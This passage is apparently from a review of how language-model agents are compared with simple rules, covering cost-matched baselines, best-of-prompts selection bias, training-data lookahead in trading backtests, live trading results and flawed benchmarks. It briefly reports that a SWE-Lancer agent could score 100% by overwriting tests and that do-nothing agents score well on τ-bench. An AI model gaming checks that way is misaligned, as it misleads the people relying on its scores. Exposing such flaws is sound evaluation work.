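The two sides also had unequal preparation. Gemini revised each program over an average of 89 rounds, using feedback that included the rewards, whereas GPT-5.2 had no practice. The comparison included no hand-written rule, although UCB would have been an obvious choice for Bandit.

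People can inspect a program for mistakes before using it, and the published Minesweeper program has two that a programmer could correct in an afternoon. The program first looks for cells that the clues prove safe. If there are none, it estimates each cell's risk by averaging the risks that neighbouring clues give. If one clue gives 50% and another 20%, the program uses 35%, although the true probability depends on how the clues combine. It also always assumes that the board has ten mines.

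Zhang and colleagues tested programs written by a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. On four grid tasks with a 7×7 view, the programs succeeded in every test episode. When they reduced the view to 5×5, the FourRooms program's success rate fell to 1%. When they showed it the whole map, the rate fell to 11% because the program couldn't handle the new input format. After Astra revised the code once, without playing any more episodes, success rose to 98.7% with the smaller view and 100% with the full map.

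This study and the one by Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill use sequential tasks, but they mainly compare against reinforcement-learning methods, so they don't show whether a model writes better policies than frontier exploration or other simple rules.

*SimpleEvol* covers heuristics written by language models for problems such as planning routes and scheduling factory jobs, where all the data are available at the start. Across ten models, frameworks with less human-designed structure benefited more from stronger models. The same may be true of hidden-state tasks, but the experiments didn't include any.

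### Baselines built by a model

Models can also write the simple baselines that many studies lack. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from published deep-learning studies and asked Claude Opus 5 to build a reasonable baseline for each. On a scale where 0% is a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the same answer, and 100% is the published method, the median baseline scored 95.5%. The baselines matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. Some baselines were not very simple, since the model could train neural networks within limits on time and hardware. For most tasks, Opus 5 could also read the published score, which gave it a target.

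All 36 tasks are supervised prediction, in which a program learns from labelled examples and takes no actions, but the approach should be easy to adapt to sequential tasks. An agent could write a frontier explorer or a base-stock rule, tune it on practice episodes and run it on the same seeds as the language model. The effort of writing a baseline is therefore no longer a good reason to omit one.

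*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) applies a similar check to systems in which a language model improves programs over many rounds.

### An equal-budget baseline

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, use a design that would also suit comparisons with classical rules. Their agents try to improve the training algorithms in ten machine-learning research projects:

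1. The agent has four hours to edit the code and test its ideas on a cheap substitute for the final metric.
2. The edited code runs from the beginning for up to 12 hours.
3. A fixed evaluator, which the agent can't access, scores the result.
4. The original code goes through steps 2 and 3 with the same hardware and time limit.

The score is 0 for a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 for the original code and 1 for the best possible result. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, but 124 of them (43%) scored below 0.1, which means they did worse than leaving the code unchanged. This would be hard to see without the original code as a baseline.

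An experimenter could give an agent the code of a base-stock rule to edit in the same way, then run the original and edited versions on new seeds. The comparison would still be unequal, because the original code gets the same running time but no equivalent of the agent's four hours of development. Chi and colleagues found that 141 of the 263 submissions that changed anything adjusted settings, budgets and the like without changing the learning procedure. Giving an automatic parameter search the same four hours would show whether the agent contributes more than tuning.

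### Comparing scores at the same cost

The argument for cost-matched comparison became prominent with *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). The paper tested simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One baseline, which retried GPT-4 at increasing temperatures, solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45. *DeltaSelect* (2026) summarises the argument as being that repeated sampling can confound comparisons between agent designs. A complicated agent may do well just because it makes more attempts.

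The remedy is to give the simple method the same number of attempts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) does this for methods that improve model-written code. With one model, a single attempt solved 96.4% of problems. With a budget of about four calls, having the model repeatedly revise its own work lowered this to 89.5%, while choosing the best of several independent attempts raised it to 98.1%.

Experimenters can also give each side the same number of trials. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compares an unaided language model with CMA-ES, a classical search method, on 48 tasks in which each method receives only the scores of the points it tries. CMA-ES beat gpt-oss-120b on 37 tasks when each had 50 trials and on 39 when each had 100. Matching only the number of trials favors the language model because it ignores the computation needed to generate each suggestion.

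If the budgets can't be equal, a plot of score against cost is more useful than a ranking. The Pareto frontier contains the systems that no other system matches or beats on both measures. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the most expensive model run was on this frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. The frontier also changed considerably when the researchers plotted tokens instead of dollars, so a report should give both.

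A cheap rule can make an agent pointless even if the agent scores higher. Suppose a rule earns 80 points at almost no cost, agent A earns 90 for $1 per episode, and agent B earns 84 for $0.60. An operator could use A in a randomly chosen 60% of episodes and the rule in the rest, which would earn an average of 86 points, two more than B, for about the same $0.60 per episode.

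## When a win comes from the benchmark

Even when both sides have the same information, tools and tuning, a language-model agent can beat a heuristic because of how researchers built the benchmark or chose what to report. There are five common ways for this to happen:

- The baseline is weak. On InventoryBench, language-model methods beat the original base-stock rule but lost to a better controller that used no language model.
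- The task instances suit one side. In the InventoryBench problems without lost orders, Gemini beat the rule when demand followed a rising trend and lost to it when demand was stable.
- The researchers try many prompts and report the best one.
- The model saw the test material during training.
- The scoring rewards an agent that does nothing.

### The best of ten prompts

Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts, each with a true average score of 50, and the measured averages have independent errors with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the ten measured averages is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the best-looking prompt scores about 50 + 1.54 × 3 = 54.6 through luck alone.

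| Equally good prompts tried | Average overstatement of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 32 | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

Suppose a heuristic also has a true score of 50 and plays so many episodes that its measured average is almost exact. The best of the ten prompts will score higher than the heuristic 99.9% of the time. A standard 5% test would wrongly find any given prompt better 2.5% of the time, but it would wrongly find at least one of the ten better 22% of the time.

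Prompts usually differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, as large as the measurement error, the prompt with the highest measured score leads the mean of all prompts by 6.5 points on average, and half of that lead reflects better quality.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of episodes and report its score on another. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did this when they tested their successful bandit prompt in 40 new runs. The same remedy applies to anything else a researcher selects by score, including temperatures, models and heuristics.

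### Trading gains that faded

Stock trading is a partially observed task, since traders can't see a company's prospects or other traders' plans. Luck also strongly affects returns, so selection can easily produce an apparent gain. Researchers usually test a strategy with a backtest, which runs it on past prices.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, point out that many published backtests of language-model traders covered short periods and few stocks; one used three stocks over three months. The stocks were often famous ones such as Tesla and Amazon, which were famous partly because their prices had already risen.

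They re-examined two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. The comparators included buying and holding, six or so trading rules, statistical forecasts and reinforcement learning. They began with four stocks over the six months for which earlier work had reported good results. These are the total returns of FinMem and two of the comparators:

| Stock | Buy and hold | ARIMA forecast | FinMem, as published | FinMem, GPT-4o-mini | FinMem, GPT-4o |
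|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 15.0% | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 23.8% | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | −4.8% | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 44.8% | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% |

In the published results, FinMem beat buy-and-hold on three of the four stocks, but in the rerun with GPT-4o it did so on only one. Earlier studies left out details such as trading costs, so the reruns may not match the original conditions exactly.

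Li and colleagues then tested the same stocks over a longer period of up to 20 years, from 2004 to 2024. The agents kept a clear lead in annual return only on Tesla, where FinAgent earned 59.8% a year and buy-and-hold earned 37.8%. Even on Tesla, a trend-following rule earned a higher return relative to its risk.

Finally, they widened the choice of stocks. For each period they drew from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market. The table shows two of their four ways of choosing stocks, at random and by strong recent returns. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility.

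| Strategy | Random stocks: annual return | Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ATR band, a trading rule | 5.1% | 0.23 | 4.3% | 0.20 |
| ARIMA forecast | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

FinAgent had the highest annual return on recent winners, but its returns were so volatile that its Sharpe ratio was well below that of buy-and-hold. The agents took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones.

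The results don't show that trading rules work well. On random stocks, both moving-average rules had negative Sharpe ratios too. The strongest simple comparator was usually buy-and-hold, which makes no trading decisions after the first.

Li and colleagues did not tune the rules for each period, and the models may have read about the test years during training. Both flaws should have helped the language models, so their loss to the rules is more convincing. But the agents used models from 2024, so newer agents need to be tested separately.

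### When the model knows what happened next

A model tested on past share prices may have learned how the test period ended if its training data included news articles and company reports, which describe those prices at length. It cannot have memorised a grid map that a program has just generated.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this knowledge directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to say, without being given any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The model named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero.

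Other researchers have found that such knowledge improves forecasts. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains separate models on text up to different dates. When a model was also trained on later text, the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on its analysis of the news rose from 3.20 to 3.65. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to recall each event. Llama-3.3-70B's forecasts were better for events it was more likely to recall, but this link disappeared for events in 2024, just after the model's training data ended.

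*HindsightBench* (2026) cites an audit of five trading-agent systems whose Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. Part of such a fall could come from a harder market, so evaluators should also test a trading rule on the periods before and after the cutoff as a control. If the rule's results hold up while the agent's collapse, memory is the likelier explanation. Telling a model to ignore what it knows isn't enough. *HindsightBench* also cites a study in which models given that instruction still performed very differently from models that lacked the knowledge.

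Researchers can instead hide the identities. Wang runs each test both with real names and "blind", using invented company names, numbered days and rescaled prices. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) uses four levels of masking on Chinese stocks and has ten automated attackers try to recover the identities. Masking makes recall harder but can't rule it out, so testing on a period after the training cutoff is cleaner.

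### Trading results from 2026

Wang's main experiment covers three periods: the 2022 bear market, the 2020 crash and rebound, and most of 2026. The 2026 period came wholly or partly after the models' training cutoffs. Six small and mid-size models traded 56 large US companies once every five trading days, in 91 runs altogether. The table gives total returns, and the models' figures are averages of the blind runs.

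| Strategy | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, lowest to highest average | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| Four other rules, lowest to highest | −6.5% to 4.9% | −16.3% to −4.2% | 2.2% to 27.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |

All the models lost less than the market in 2022, largely because they kept much of their money in cash. Wang separates such effects from stock picking by estimating alpha, the part of a return that remains after accounting for exposure to the whole market and to broad groups such as growth stocks. No run had a statistically significant alpha. One year is too short to detect a modest alpha in a single run, but the average over all runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This is good evidence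 against a large positive alpha on average.

Two runs of the same model that differed only in their seed scored 5.2 points apart on average. If returns are roughly normal, this implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best of ten such runs would then score about 7 points above the model's true average, which is most of the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models of 2026.

Live trading removes the memory problem because the outcomes have not happened yet. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two groups of agents that they run on cryptocurrency markets. In the first, 3,505 agents traded their users' real money for 21 days, and 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit. High fees and a rule that periodically eliminated the weakest token made this market unusually harsh.

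The agents in the second group traded mostly with simulated money at live prices. In a four-day window in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human traders with accounts of similar size. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders, but the simulation favoured the agents by ignoring some trading costs. As a group, the agents lost money even before fees. When Barton and colleagues replayed the agents' past positions with fixed exit rules, the average result improved by 0.39% per position.

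ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes Alpha Arena, in which eight leading models traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money. The same report cites a count of 11 trading contests, all of which had at least one profitable model, though the median model made money in only two. If eight models each independently had an even chance of a profit, at least one would make money 99.6% of the time, so a profitable winner is very weak evidence of skill.

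Kimi K2.5 won the six-week live test in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, which found large differences in risk-taking. Six weeks is too short to show whether Kimi K2.5 won through skill or because the risks it took happened to suit those weeks.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that appears to be an exception, but its return is little evidence about the language model because the account ran on the system's deterministic fallback rules. The simulated-money account earned 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, but it also fell further from its peak than the fund did.

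### Scoring that rewards doing nothing

In Wang's 2022 test, Claude Haiku 5.5 had almost no exposure to the market and earned 1.4% in its blind run. It beat the S&P 500 fund by 20 points, but an account that held only cash would have done so too. A benchmark that ranked agents by their lead over the market would have rewarded the model for staying almost entirely out of it.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns only empty replies passes them all and scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. Separate scores for allowed and forbidden requests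 would have exposed this, because the empty-reply agent fails practically every request that requires an action.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. It has task validity if an agent can succeed only by using the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, and every agent with that ability can succeed. It has outcome validity if the scoring correctly recognises success. They found flaws in task validity in seven of ten popular benchmarks, and flaws in outcome validity in seven. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests, without solving any task.

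Some benchmark flaws make agents look worse instead. OSWorld tests agents on operating a computer, and changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

ARC Prize screened its games with random play, and for sequential tasks a do-nothing policy is an easy check to add. In InventoryBench, that policy would never order stock. Because the benchmark counts losses as zero, never ordering would score at least as well as a policy that loses money on every problem.

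### Using language models to audit benchmarks

Language models can help find such faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software set-up, and prompts it to find contradictions among them. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. One task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the scoring program checked for ordinary drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

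Tu and colleagues also compared BenchGuard with a human review of 50 biology tasks. The reviewers corrected 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of them (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13. The audit cost less than $15.

The audit doesn't replace a human reviewer. The five models produced 383 findings, 272 of which matched none of the reviewers' corrections. Some of these pointed to real inconsistencies the reviewers had missed, but many were minor. Tu and colleagues needed less than an hour to sort through them.

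The method should carry over to many games with hidden information, although neither of these benchmarks is one. Their instructions, simulator, scoring code and reference policy can contradict each other in the same way. If the prompt gives a delivery time of two weeks but the simulator uses three, a model that plans correctly from the prompt will order too little, and a rule written by someone who read the code will avoid that error.

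### The same faults can favour the rule

Wang's trend-following rule earned more than any model did on average in 2020 and 2026, but it was the best of five rules in those years, and a trader would have had to choose it in advance. In 2026, four of the six models did better on average than any of the other four rules, and in 2022 five of the six lost less than trend following.

The choice of stocks also helped any strategy that held them for a long time. Wang's 56 companies are large today, so many of them had risen since 2020. Buying equal amounts of all of them in 2020 returned 40.1%, more than twice the return of the S&P 500 fund. Trend following buys rising stocks and keeps them, so some of its 67.4% return probably comes from the choice of stocks too.

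Leaks can also help a rule. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so an evening headline is paired with that afternoon's closing price. With this error, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it used each headline only after publication and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

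In other tasks, researchers may choose a problem because textbooks already give a good rule for it. A benchmark of only Tiger problems, or only inventory problems with stable demand, would show that rules are better on problems where people already knew they worked well. Researchers may also give the rule an exact model of the task that nobody would have in practice, such as the true demand distribution.

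A harness can also lower the language model's score, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness did by discarding GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning. A heuristic that scored 80% would have beaten Astra in that harness but lost to it in the one that kept the reasoning.

### Average performance and reliability

A real gain in average score can still be of little use if the agent is unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions:

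- Consistency: does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it still succeed when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail?
- Safety: how often does it break important rules, and how serious are the consequences?

One measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. A task that the agent solves half of the time contributes 0, one that it solves 80% of the time contributes 0.36, and one that it always solves contributes 1. A task that it never solves also contributes 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score.

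To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues wrote five equivalent versions of each instruction, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats of data. Most models handled failed tools and new formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied greatly between models, though the newest ones generally did somewhat better.

In recent models, stated confidence is closer to the actual success rate, but on GAIA the models have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of episodes and always reports 80% confidence. Its confidence is correct on average but does not help an operator decide which episodes to check. If its confidence were much lower in the episodes it was about to fail, the operator could use a heuristic in those episodes instead.

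Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Serious safety violations were rare in the newest models. The most common violation in τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study didn't include hand-written rules, which have different strengths and weaknesses. A base-stock rule doesn't use the written instructions, so rewording them can't affect it, and it always produces the same order from the same data. But its code may stop working if someone renames a column, and it gives no warning when demand no longer fits its assumptions.

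### Tests that separate the explanations

Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new tasks and let experimenters change the conditions. Such changes can show where a gain comes from, because a real improvement in decision-making and a benchmark effect predict different results:

| Test | If the model makes better decisions | If the benchmark produced the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Run the chosen prompt on new instances of the same kind | The lead stays about the same | The lead shrinks, by about 4.6 points in the ten-prompt example |
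| Use events after the training cutoff, or hide names and dates | The lead over a rule on the same data remains | The lead shrinks because the model can no longer rely on memory |
| Reword the instructions without changing their meaning | Scores change little | Scores fall because the researchers fitted the wording to the test |
| Change the parameters and retune the rule | The model still leads | The lead disappears because the old rule was badly tuned |
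| Replace useful text with text about something else | The lead shrinks, if it came from reading the text | The lead stays, so it had another source |
| Add do-nothing and random policies | Both score far below the model | One of them scores close to the model |

Retuning the rule matters because changing the parameters alone can make a weak model look strong. Take the version of Tiger that ends when a door opens, and suppose a model has learned the best rule, which is to wait until one side leads by three sounds. The experimenter then lowers the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%:

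| Policy | Accuracy 85% | Accuracy 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule, lead of two | 4.0 | −18.4 |
| Model that always waits for a lead of three | 5.2 | −12.2 |
| Rule retuned for each accuracy | 5.2 | −9.8 |

The model didn't adapt to the change, even though its advantage over the old rule grows from 1.2 to 6.2 points. The retuned rule, which waits for a lead of four, beats the model by 2.4 points. A model that understood the change would also score about −9.8.

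A model that adapts without help saves the work of retuning. An operator who expects frequent changes should therefore compare the model with both the old rule, which would stay in use until someone noticed the change, and the retuned rule that would then replace it.

In Wang's study, the models that traded actively tended to buy the stocks with the best news, but there is no clear sign that the news helped them. Wang gave two of these models no headlines in one set of runs and headlines about the wrong companies in another. Their returns changed by −0.3 and −2.2 points on average, and both 95% intervals included zero.

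GPT-6 Astra's FourRooms program almost always failed when Zhang and colleagues reduced its view, but it worked again after one revision. Testing the finished program unchanged measures how well it copes with change, while allowing a revision measures how well Astra can adapt it.

The drop from an old test to a new one is also noisy. Suppose a model leads a rule by 5 points on the original instances and by 1 point on new ones, each with a standard error of 2 points. The drop is 4 points with a standard error of 2.8, so it could easily be chance. The researcher can't conclude from it that the original lead was false. But the researcher should use the 1-point lead as the estimate of the gain, because nobody chose the prompt, the model or the rule by looking at the new instances.
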